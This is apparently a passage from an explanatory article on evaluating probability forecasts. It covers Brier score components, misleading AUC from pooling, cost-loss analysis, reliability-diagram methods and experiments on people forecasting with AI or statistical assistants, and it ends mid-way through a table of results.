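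If it rains on 30% of days, always forecasting a 50% chance of rain gives a Brier score of 0.25, and always forecasting 30% gives 0.21. Someone who moves from the first forecast to the second improves their score without learning to tell any two days apart. Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that it matters more for a score to be proper than to treat constant forecasts equally, which is a good reason to keep the Brier score and publish its calibration and discrimination components next to it, so that readers can see where an improvement came from. Both components are needed because calibration alone makes a forecaster who always gives the base rate look good.

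### Three measures of a language model's confidence

Research on language models often reports calibration alone, usually as ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three ways of estimating whether a model's answer is right, using five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions.

The first signal was verbal confidence: the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted that label to a probability. The second came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before the model starts to answer. The third was the agreement among ten answers to the same question.

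The three signals had similar ECEs: 0.036 for verbal confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. The difference between the best and the worst could easily be due to chance. But the ECEs were calculated on different sets of questions, because not every signal was usable for every model and task. Verbal confidence was scored on about 1,200 questions, and each of the others on about 2,400.

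For a fairer comparison, Ghosh and colleagues used only the 842 questions for which they had all three signals. The model answered 28% of them correctly.

| | Verbal confidence | Internal probe | Agreement among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 10 bins (lower is better) | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
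| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.171 | 0.152 | 0.147 |

On the matched questions, the ECEs are no longer nearly equal, and agreement has twice the ECE of verbal confidence. But agreement also has twice the resolution and the best Brier score, so selecting the signal with the lowest ECE would have meant selecting the least informative one.

Verbal confidence had a low ECE for the same reason the base-rate forecaster did. After calibration, it stayed close to the share of correct answers, and it never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. It was hardly informative before calibration either. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of the models' responses were 90 or higher.

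These results come from one family of small models and ten of the thirty combinations the researchers tested. Some of each signal's resolution probably also comes from separating easy tasks from hard ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones within a task. Agreement also takes about ten times as much computation.

### Comparing questions with different base rates

Reporting calibration and discrimination separately doesn't help if the forecasts being compared answer different questions. The Brier score's uncertainty term is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% but only 0.0475 at 5%, so an AI system could score five times better than a person just because it answered questions about rarer events. CAWCR warns meteorologists that forecasts may likewise become more accurate simply because the weather was easier to predict.

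The timing of a forecast has a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the Prophet Arena benchmark for AI forecasters, notes that an event can be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the outcome. The benchmark compares models with the market's forecast at the same moment and leaves out forecasts from the last three hours.

Even when all forecasters answer the same questions, mixing base rates affects which skills the average score rewards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. Always stating the right base rate scores about 0.149. A forecaster who does this on the first 50 but predicts the other 50 perfectly scores 0.125. Another forecaster, who states the 5% base rate for every rare event, could match that score by giving calibrated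 forecasts of 28% and 72% on the first 50. The average therefore rewards perfect prediction of rare events, which might include wars and pandemics, no more than a moderate ability to predict questions with a 50% base rate.

Some benchmarks adjust scores for question difficulty. ForecastBench used an adjusted Brier score for its official ranking until March 2026 and now uses an index based on that score. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the adjustment subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty. This makes it fairer to compare systems that answered different questions, but the adjusted score doesn't show whether a system that scores better is better calibrated or discriminates better.

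Another option is to divide the Brier score by the score from forecasting the base rate. MacKay objects that this also stretches the differences due to skill, and concludes that scores can't be compared fairly between tournaments whose events had different frequencies. Subtracting a difficulty estimate avoids the stretching, but the largest possible improvement still depends on the base rate. A perfect forecaster can improve on the base-rate forecast by 0.25 on questions with a 50% base rate, but by only 0.0475 on questions with a 5% base rate.

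### How pooling questions can inflate AUC

AUC can rise when evaluators pool groups of questions that have different base rates, even though it doesn't depend directly on the base rate. Thomas Hamill, an American meteorologist, once published a ROC curve for five-day wind forecasts that looked much better than experience suggested it should. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, explained how this can happen using an imaginary planet with two small islands, where people know each island's climate but can't otherwise predict the weather.

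Suppose that 80% of days are warm on one island and 20% on another, and that a forecaster on each island states the local figure every day. Neither forecaster can tell warm days from cold ones, so the AUC on each island is 0.5. Pooling the two records, if they are equally long, raises the AUC to 0.80. A randomly chosen warm day has a 0.8 probability of coming from the warm island, as does a randomly chosen cold day of coming from the cold island. The forecasts are therefore in the right order in 64% of pairs and tied in another 32%, with each tie counting as half. The pooled Brier score is 0.16, which looks like a large improvement on the 0.25 from always forecasting the pooled base rate of 50%.

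In Hamill and Juras's simulations, apparent skill increased as the climates became more different. When the climates were very different, almost any forecast looked nearly perfect, which made it hard to tell a good forecasting system from a mediocre one. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately and averaging the results if a single figure is necessary.

An AUC calculated across problems can also hide a failure to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same problem. Published probes of language models' internal activations have predicted whether a model will solve a problem with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.95, sometimes after only the first four tokens (words or parts of words) of its reasoning. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed one of these probes and got an AUC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, which is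 no better than guessing.

The probe was recognizing hard problems rather than bad attempts. On 192,000 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that ignored the reasoning altogether had an AUC of 0.873. Bulut gives a formula that separates the two abilities:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Pair each successful attempt with each failed one, and let $\lambda$ be the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. Many studies collect only one attempt per problem, so $\lambda$ is zero and their AUC can't show whether a probe can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem.

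Which AUC matters depends on the use. The pooled figure is relevant to a company that wants to send hard problems to a stronger model, but not to one that wants to stop failing attempts early. Similarly, an AI forecaster could earn a high AUC on a mixed benchmark by assigning low probabilities to the kinds of question that usually resolve "no", even if it couldn't distinguish between questions of the same kind.

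Pooling data sets can also lower AUC. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated two sets of breast scans. When the simulated model gave higher scores to every scan in one set, the combined AUC was too high if that set had more cancers and too low if it had fewer.

Pooling tasks can even reverse the ranking of two confidence measures. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) describes a measure that separates right and wrong answers perfectly within each of three tasks, but gives every answer in the third task more confidence than any in the second, and every answer in the second more than any in the first. When the tasks are equally common, a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer come from the same task a third of the time, and the measure always orders them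 correctly. When they come from different tasks, it orders them correctly half the time. Its pooled AUC is therefore only 0.67, so it ranks below a measure with an AUC of 0.71 in every task.

Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 measures of uncertainty on 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B. In 66 of the 595 pairs, one measure did better than the other in all four tasks but worse on some mixture of them. They searched every possible mixture, including ones that may never occur in practice, so the result doesn't show that such reversals are common. Putting each measure's scores on the same scale in every task removed all 66 reversals.

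### What forecasts cost the people who use them

Whether a hidden gain or loss matters depends on what people do with the forecasts. Meteorologists study this with the cost-loss model, in which someone faces a possible loss $L$ and can pay $C$ for full protection. If the loss has probability $p$, the expected loss without protection is $pL$, so protection is worth buying when $p$ is greater than $C/L$, the person's decision threshold.

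In the example with 200 questions, suppose each "yes" causes a loss of 100 unless the person has bought protection. Protection costs 20, so the threshold for buying it is 20%. The unaided forecasts are all 35% or 65%, so someone who relies on them buys protection every time and pays 200 × 20 = 4,000. Someone who relies on the aided forecasts buys no protection on the 100 questions forecast at 5%, and the event happens on 25 of these, for a loss of 2,500. Protection on the other 100 questions costs 2,000, so the total is 4,500.

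When protection costs 30, the unaided forecasts still lead to protection every time, for a total of 6,000. The aided forecasts lead to 2,500 in losses and 3,000 in protection costs, or 5,500 in total. The table also covers some other protection costs and the aided forecasts after recalibration to 25% and 75%.

| Cost of protection | Unaided | Aided | Aided, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
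| 10 | 2,000 | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| 50 | 8,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 10,000 |

People with thresholds between 25% and 75% are better off with the aided forecasts. Those with thresholds between 5% and 25% are worse off, because the forecasts are too extreme and lead them to skip protection they should have bought. For the same reason, people with thresholds between 75% and 95% buy protection they shouldn't have. At the remaining thresholds, the aided forecasts make no difference. The tied Brier scores hide these gains and losses, much as an average over people would if an assistant helped some of its users and harmed others.

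A Murphy diagram shows performance at every threshold. For each threshold $\theta$, it plots the average of a penalty that depends on the kind of mistake:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 2\theta & \text{for a false alarm} \\ 2(1-\theta) & \text{for a missed event} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalties reflect how much worse off the person is than with perfect foresight. A false alarm wastes the cost of protection, which is a share $\theta$ of the loss. A missed event causes the full loss when protection would have cost only that share, so the avoidable part is $1-\theta$. The factor of 2 makes the area under the curve equal to the Brier score. For example, someone who forecasts $x$ for an event that doesn't happen gives a false alarm at every threshold below $x$, and

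$$\int_0^x 2\theta\,d\theta = x^2$$

which is the Brier penalty.

In the example, the unaided curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.35 as the threshold goes from 0 to 35%. It then stays flat until 65% and falls to 0. The aided curve jumps to 0.25 at a threshold of 5% and stays there until 95%. The area under each curve is 0.2275, but the curves cross at 25% and 75%.

If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first does at least as well for every user and on every proper score. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts and found that those from the US agency NOAA were better than the Korean Space Weather Agency's at every threshold, so the choice of score didn't affect how the two ranked. Loveday and colleagues note that if the curves cross, some pair of proper scores will rank the forecasters differently.

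The Australian thunderstorm forecasts are an example of crossing curves. The meteorologists' edited forecasts matched or beat the automated ones at most thresholds, but did worse at thresholds from 22% to 29%. This happened because meteorologists regularly lowered their probabilities to just under 30% to agree with the Bureau's thunderstorm outlook, in which "possible" means a chance below 30%. The change helped people with thresholds of 30% or more, who stopped getting false alarms, but people with thresholds just below 30% still got a warning each time. The average score showed an improvement, which hid the worse result for these users.

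The cost-loss model is a simplification, since protection often works only partly and few people know their exact threshold. But evaluators usually know something about the decisions forecasts will inform. If a city cancels its fireworks when the chance of a storm exceeds 60%, the forecasts' performance near 60% matters more to the city than their average performance over all thresholds.

### Does poor calibration matter if someone can correct it?

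Some evaluators care most about discrimination because they think calibration is easier to fix. Loveday and colleagues treat discrimination as a measure of a forecasting system's potential. The cost table supports this view, since after recalibration the aided forecasts never cost more than the unaided ones and sometimes cost much less. On this view, an AI assistant that improves discrimination is worth having even if it makes people's forecasts too extreme.

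But the last column of the table assumes that people know to read a 5% forecast as 25%, which they can learn only from a record of similar forecasts. Some forecasters build up this record much faster than others. A market-risk model produces about 250 forecasts a year, and each outcome is known the next day. The inflation surveys produce four a year, and each outcome is known a year later. A company deciding whether to buy a competitor, or a government judging whether a neighbor will invade, may have no record of similar forecasts.

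An AI system that works alone can answer thousands of questions, so its developers can quickly build a record of its forecasts, although they may need a new one when the model changes. A record is harder to build for a person who uses an assistant, because the final forecast also depends on how much that person trusts the assistant. A correction based on other people's forecasts might help, but only if this person makes similar errors.

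Without a forecaster's track record, people have to take a forecast at face value. Suppose a company must decide once whether to pay 20 for protection against a loss of 100, and the aided forecaster gives the event a 5% chance. That implies an expected loss of 5, so the company doesn't buy protection. But in the example, events marked 5% happened 25% of the time, so the expected loss is actually 25. The unaided forecaster would have said 35% or 65%, and either forecast would have led the company to buy protection. The company is therefore better off asking the unaided forecaster for this decision, even though the aided one knows more.

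## How much data does it take to tell the two apart?

Measuring calibration and discrimination takes a longer record of forecasts than measuring the total score. On a short record, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can look miscalibrated. If the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on each of six days, it may rain on five of them by chance. The observed frequency is then 83%, so the forecaster appears to be off by 33 percentage points.

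These chance errors don't cancel over many groups of forecasts, because calibration error squares them. If a forecaster is calibrated, the expected squared gap in group $k$ is $e_k(1-e_k)/n_k$. Weighting each group by $n_k/N$ cancels the $n_k$, which leaves

$$\text{expected calibration error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k e_k(1-e_k)$$

Suppose the forecaster says 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% equally often. The sum is 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.85, so the expected calibration error is 0.85/N. The table gives this figure for three record lengths, along with the expected values of the other measures.

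| | 30 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.028 | 0.0085 | 0.00085 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| Uncertainty | 0.244 | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| ECE | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 |

A calibration error of 0.028 corresponds to a typical gap of 17 percentage points, all of it due to chance. Chance also inflates resolution, because it scatters the groups' observed frequencies in a way that looks like an ability to tell cases apart. The Brier score is right on average because the noise enters its components with opposite signs and cancels, but it still varies from one record to the next, with a standard error of about 0.035 after 30 forecasts.

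Bröcker warns in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) that the components measured on a record overstate what recalibration could achieve. After 30 forecasts, recalibrating the forecaster in the table appears to improve the Brier score from 0.170 to 0.142. But the forecaster was already calibrated, so applying the same adjustment to new forecasts would worsen their expected score to 0.198.

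Ferro and Fricker (2012) proposed subtracting an estimate of the noise from the calibration error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

In the example, this correction averages 0.85/N, exactly the amount due to chance. Resolution needs a slightly different correction, because chance also moves the base rate. Uncorrected resolution can be too low, for instance when a forecaster uses only two values and is nearly always right. Ferro and Fricker showed that no method can remove the bias completely.

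Correcting the bias in the estimates doesn't remove their scatter. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) simulated 100 records of 250 forecasts each. The true calibration error was 0.034 and the true resolution was 0.029, so the forecasts were slightly worse than always forecasting the base rate. The estimates of both components were about 0.003 too high on average. The correction removed most of this bias, but the corrected calibration error still had a standard deviation of 0.012, more than twice the difference between the two true values.

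### Why bins cause trouble

The forecaster in the table used only five probabilities, but people and AI systems often give almost as many different probabilities as there are questions. If no two forecasts are the same, every group contains one question and has an observed frequency of 0% or 100%. Calibration error then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals the whole uncertainty term, so even someone who picks numbers at random seems to discriminate perfectly.

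Analysts therefore sort forecasts into bins, but the result can depend heavily on which bins they choose. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. They used 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different reliability diagrams. The 10-bin diagram has a sharp spike at about 25%, in a bin with few forecasts. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts don't solve the problem, because many forecasts may share a value that falls on the edge of a bin.

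Using more bins also leaves fewer forecasts in each, which adds noise that can be mistaken for miscalibration. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), whether the more accurate networks had a higher or lower ECE after recalibration depended on the number of bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins increases with the number of forecasts.

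Wide bins have a different problem, which is that the three parts no longer add up to the Brier score. Suppose one bin contains 50 forecasts of 60% and 50 of 80%, all of them calibrated. Their Brier score is the average of 0.24 and 0.16, or 0.20. Murphy's formulas see only that the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, which implies a score of 0.21. The missing 0.01 is the benefit of distinguishing the 60% questions from the 80% ones. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that two more terms make the sum exact:

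$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty} + V - C$$

$V$ is the average squared distance between each forecast and its bin's average forecast, and $C$ is twice the covariance of forecasts and outcomes within bins. In the example, $V$ is 0.01 and $C$ is 0.02.

Stephenson and colleagues binned 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature in the tropical Pacific to calculate Murphy's three parts of the Brier score. When they used only a few bins, the parts added up to as much as 25% more than the true score. They suggest counting the two extra terms that account for the difference as part of resolution, which then depends less on the width of the bins. The mismatch is usually small with narrow bins. When Siegert used ten bins for ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden, the parts added up to 0.0875 instead of 0.0868.

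Recalibrating by binning can also do damage, because it replaces all the probabilities in a bin with a single number. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a version of this method that an earlier paper, which measured only calibration, had recommended because it gave image classifiers a very low calibration error. On a set of images in 100 categories, the method reduced calibration error by more than 90%, but it also reduced discrimination by about 80%, and accuracy fell from 78% to 48%.

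### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose CORP, a method that chooses the bins automatically. It assumes that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones, and finds the recalibrated probabilities that best fit the outcomes under this condition. The calculation uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which is simple enough to do by hand for eight forecasts.

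| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

We sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and look for places where the outcome falls from 1 to 0. The first is between 20%, where the event happened, and 30%, where it didn't, so we pool these two and give both their average, 1/2. The outcome at 40% is 0, which is below 1/2, so we add it to the pool, and the average falls to 1/3. This is still above the 0 to the left of the pool, so we don't need to extend the pool in that direction. The outcomes at 60% and 70% are also in the wrong order, and pooling them gives 1/2. The last two outcomes are both 1, so the recalibrated values now never fall as the forecasts rise.

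The components follow from Siegert's method of scoring three sets of forecasts. The issued forecasts have a Brier score of 0.200, the recalibrated ones 0.146, and a constant forecast of the base rate 0.250. Calibration error is therefore 0.200 − 0.146 = 0.054, and discrimination is 0.250 − 0.146 = 0.104. (With only eight forecasts, much of both is likely to be noise.)

The components always add up exactly and neither can be negative. If Murphy's groups already have frequencies that rise with the forecast, the two methods give the same answer. No other recalibration that keeps the forecasts in order would score better on the same data, whichever proper score the analyst uses. For Niamey, the uncertainty term is 0.244 and the other results include:

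| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |
| Same model, statistically corrected | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
| Statistical forecast from past data | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |

The corrected model and the statistical forecast are about equally well calibrated, but the statistical forecast has nearly twice the discrimination. The remaining calibration errors may be partly noise, since the calibrated forecaster with five values would have an expected error of 0.009 after 92 forecasts.

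To judge how much of a diagram is noise, Dimitriadis and colleagues add one of two kinds of band. A *consistency band* shows where the curve would probably lie if the forecasts were calibrated. To draw it, they simulate outcomes in which each event happens with its stated probability, and run the algorithm on them. They repeat this many times and mark the range that contains, say, 90% of the results at each forecast value. The band surrounds the diagonal, and a curve that leaves it is evidence of miscalibration.

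A *confidence band* surrounds the estimated curve instead and shows which true frequencies are compatible with the data. The computer follows the same steps but simulates outcomes from the recalibrated probabilities. An evaluator needs the first kind of band to test whether an assistant's users are miscalibrated at all, and the confidence band to estimate how often their 90% forecasts come true.

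CORP also had smaller errors than binning in nearly all of the simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, except that using very few bins did slightly better when the true frequency hardly varied with the forecast. CORP still needs a lot of data. Halving the error of its curve takes about four times as many forecasts if the forecasts take only a few distinct values, and about eight times as many if nearly every forecast is different.

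### What CORP assumes

The assumption that frequencies rise with forecasts is usually reasonable, and it prevents spikes like the one at Niamey. The bands also assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for rain on successive days.

CORP can overfit because it fits its curve to the same outcomes it scores. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) found that this happens most at the lowest and highest forecasts. In the example with eight forecasts, the algorithm raised the 80% and 90% forecasts to 100% based on only two events.

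With enough data, the problem becomes small. In *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100,000 insurance policies with known correct premiums. The usual calculation overstated calibration error by about 3%. Another formula, which measures the distance between the issued and recalibrated premiums without using the claims again, understated it by 19%. Few studies of people will have 100,000 outcomes. Resin lists the biases of such estimates as a subject for future research.

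One remedy is to fit the recalibration on some of the questions and score it on the others, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend. A component can then come out negative, but this at least shows that there isn't enough data. Dimitriadis and Puke chose their straight-line recalibration partly because it is less prone to overfitting. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), a study of AI models, uses CORP only to describe where a difference in Brier scores comes from, and bases its conclusions on the scores themselves, measured on new data.

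### What a study of AI assistance needs

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs participants to state probabilities. Yes-or-no answers are enough to calculate accuracy but not to draw a reliability diagram. Ratings on a graded scale also allow the evaluator to calculate AUC, but they may not be probabilities. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, readers of chest scans rated their suspicion of cancer from 0 to 100. They knew that the set contained more cancers than usual but not how many, so a rating of 70 didn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of cancer.

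Each person also has to answer enough questions that have since resolved. In the earlier example, where an assistant made a person better informed but over-extreme, the true differences were 0.04 in calibration error and 0.10 in AUC. If the errors with and without assistance are independent, the difference in calibration error is about three times its standard error after 200 questions, and the difference in AUC is about twice its standard error. After 30 questions, each difference is no larger than its standard error, so a study of that length would usually miss both effects. Both effects are large, and smaller ones would take more questions to detect. A study may need hundreds of questions per person to judge individuals.

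The questions should be the same with and without assistance, so that base rates and difficulty don't differ. Radiologists have a standard design for this, the *multi-reader multi-case* study. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires such a study before a new imaging test goes on the market. In the lung cancer study, each reader judged half the cases with AI and half without, waited a month so that they would forget the cases, and then judged them again with the two conditions swapped.

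Forecasting studies can't easily copy the second round, because a month of news may have changed the right answer. Instead, they can give each person the assistant for a different random half of the questions. About half the participants then answer any given question with help and half without, at the same time.

The assistant may also have access to other people's forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a model may have seen prediction-market prices in its training data or may find them with a search. People using such an assistant could improve just by copying the market. To rule this out, researchers can block those sources or show the same prices to the people without the assistant.

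### Many forecasts, few outcomes

A study can collect thousands of forecasts and still measure calibration imprecisely. Suppose that 500 people all give a 70% chance to each of 20 unrelated events. That makes 10,000 forecasts but only 20 outcomes, so the standard error of the observed frequency is about 10 percentage points. Recruiting another 500 people to forecast the same events wouldn't reduce it. An analysis that treated the 10,000 forecasts as independent would give a standard error of half a point, which is far too small.

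For this reason, the analysis has to resample questions as well as people. It draws a new set of participants at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, does the same for questions, and recalculates the effect of the assistant. The spread of the results over many repetitions indicates the uncertainty. Resampling only people or only questions treats the other as fixed, so resampling only people shows how the effect might vary if other people answered the same questions. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* makes the same distinction for radiologists and the cases they read, and recommends at least four radiologists for conclusions that generalize to both other radiologists and other cases. Forecasting experiments usually have plenty of people but too few questions. *AI-Augmented Predictions*, for example, had 991 participants and six questions.

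Linked outcomes make the shortage worse. Ten questions about whether a party will win ten different states can all go wrong together if the polls are wrong. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the errors within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ questions are worth about as much as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 100 questions are worth only about 18. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing questions on unrelated subjects, and should resample whole groups of linked questions rather than single ones.

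### Pooling people or scoring them one by one

When each person has answered only a few dozen questions, putting everyone's forecasts into one reliability diagram reduces the noise, but it can hide individual people's errors. Suppose events happen 65% of the time when one person says 80%, and 95% of the time when another does. Each has a calibration error of 0.0225 on those forecasts. If both say 80% equally often, the pooled frequency is 80%, so the pooled calibration error is zero.

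If everyone answers the same questions, pooling reduces resolution by exactly as much as it reduces calibration error, because the average Brier score and the uncertainty term stay the same. Pooled figures therefore describe the forecasts for a reader who doesn't know who made them, and for that reader, events forecast at 80% do happen 80% of the time. But an assistant that made half its users' forecasts too extreme and the other half's too cautious could leave the pooled diagram almost unchanged.

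Scoring each person separately would reveal such differences but bring back the bias of small samples. Averaging over many people reduces the scatter but not the bias. If 500 perfectly calibrated people each make 30 forecasts with the five values from the first example, their average calibration error will be 0.028.

This bias cancels in a comparison of forecasts with and without AI only if people use about the same number of different probabilities in both conditions. Using ten evenly spaced values instead of five roughly doubles the calibration error due to chance, and also raises measured resolution. If an assistant encourages people to say 37% or 62% where they would otherwise have said 40% or 60%, measured calibration error and resolution can both rise even though the people have learned nothing and are no worse calibrated. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for an effect of the assistant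 by estimating the recalibration on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

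## What have experiments with AI forecasting assistants shown about people?

People often forecast more accurately with an AI assistant, but experiments haven't shown whether this comes from better calibration or better discrimination. Most researchers have reported only total scores or errors. Some of these totals still limit the possible values of one component. One project has published its participants' probabilities, so anyone could calculate both components.

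### Statistical models as advisers

The first large experiments came before chatbots. For nearly three years, until May 2020, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which teams tried to beat a human crowd by combining people with statistical models. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes an eight-month trial of one such system, SAGE, in 2019, with 398 questions on subjects such as exchange rates, elections and disease outbreaks.

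The SAGE team randomly assigned 547 paid online workers to three versions of its website. The first showed charts of past data. The second added a forecast from an ARIMA model, which extrapolates a series of numbers from its past values. The third also let people adjust the model. A control group of 538 people used a different website without charts or models.

SAGE's best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the original 0 to 2 scale, about 10% better than the 0.3398 for the best combination of the control group's forecasts. Not all of this improvement came from giving people advice. Benjamin and colleagues got 31% of it by applying SAGE's method of combining forecasts to the control group alone. Adding the SAGE participants' forecasts brought this to 97%, but also doubled the size of the crowd. Adding the models' own forecasts supplied the rest.

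The 31% probably includes some calibration. Methods for combining forecasts often push the crowd's average towards 0 or 100% to make it less cautious, and changing how far they push it is a kind of recalibration. SAGE's best method stood out mainly because it pushed it less, especially early in the trial.

The model forecasts made little difference to individuals' scores. Benjamin and colleagues standardized the scores on each question, so a difference of 1 is one standard deviation. People who saw charts and model forecasts averaged 0.039, and people who saw only charts averaged 0.051 (lower is better). The control group did better than both, at −0.021, but it used a different website, which makes that comparison less reliable. The model forecasts seemed to help the most skilled forecasters, however.

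One reason for the small effect is that people mostly ignored the model. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, analyzed an earlier tournament on the same platform. They assumed that a person who would have said $x$ alone, and who sees a machine forecast $m$, says

$$y = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)m$$

They couldn't observe what each person would have said alone, so they estimated it from a randomly chosen group who saw only the charts. The average $\alpha$ was 0.86. At that value, someone who would have said 90% alone would say about 84% after seeing a machine forecast of 50%.

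Even this small weight made people's forecasts more alike. The variance of the forecasts on a question was 0.073 without the machine forecast and 0.052 with it. The formula predicts about the same drop, since $0.86^2 \times 0.073 = 0.054$. Less variance improves the average person's Brier score, because on any one question

$$\text{average Brier score} = (\text{average forecast} - \text{outcome})^2 + \text{variance of the forecasts}$$

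If the average forecast had stayed the same, the drop in variance would have improved the average score by 0.021. An assistant can therefore improve individuals' average score just by reducing the scatter among their forecasts, without making the crowd better informed.

People gave the machine's forecast more weight when it was more extreme than their own in the direction they already leaned, which could harm their calibration. For the less skilled half of the forecasters, the weight was about 13% in such cases and 7% otherwise. If one of them would have said 70% alone, a machine forecast of 90% raises this by 2.5 points, while one of 50% lowers it by only 1.4, so over many questions the forecasts drift slightly towards the extremes. Abeliuk and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but in their simulations this habit had only a marginal effect on total accuracy, and mostly when the machine's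 forecasts were poor.

Benjamin and colleagues report only total scores, but they have put the 2019 probabilities in a public archive, the Harvard Dataverse. Of the 398 questions, 205 had just two possible answers, so an analyst could split the Brier scores on those into calibration and discrimination and compare people who saw the model with people who saw only charts. The model made forecasts for only 177 questions, and participants chose which questions to answer, so the analyst would have to compare the groups on the same questions. The participants made 73,293 forecasts, but the much smaller number of outcomes would limit the precision of the results.

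*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes another hybrid system, for predicting the results of vaccine trials. Forecasters worked out their own base rates from a database of clinical trials, and a statistical model then combined these base rates with the forecasters' probability estimates.

### A helpful chatbot and a biased one

A chatbot can explain its forecast and answer questions about it, which might make people more willing to listen. *AI-Augmented Predictions* came out in final form in 2025, but the researchers collected the data on 21 November 2023. They recruited 1,152 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check or never used their chatbot, which left 991. Each person forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as the dollar's value in rubles and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean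 that month.

Two of the three groups used GPT-4-Turbo, which was new at the time. One group's chatbot was instructed to behave like a "superforecaster" (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), which included starting from base rates and weighing the evidence on both sides. The other group's chatbot was instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group used DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, instructed not to make forecasts. Everyone had to message their chatbot at least once but could ignore it after that.

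The researchers measured accuracy by the absolute difference between a person's forecast and the true value. Some answers were wrong by several orders of magnitude, so the researchers dropped the largest and smallest 5% of the errors. They then divided the errors on each question by the control group's standard deviation to average across questions. The table also gives the error of each GPT-4-Turbo assistant when the researchers simply asked it for a forecast.

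| | Helpful assistant's own error | Biased assistant's own error | Control group | People with helpful assistant | People with biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sea arrivals in Europe | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in a day | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
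| AI papers posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar in rubles | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average without Bitcoin | | | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

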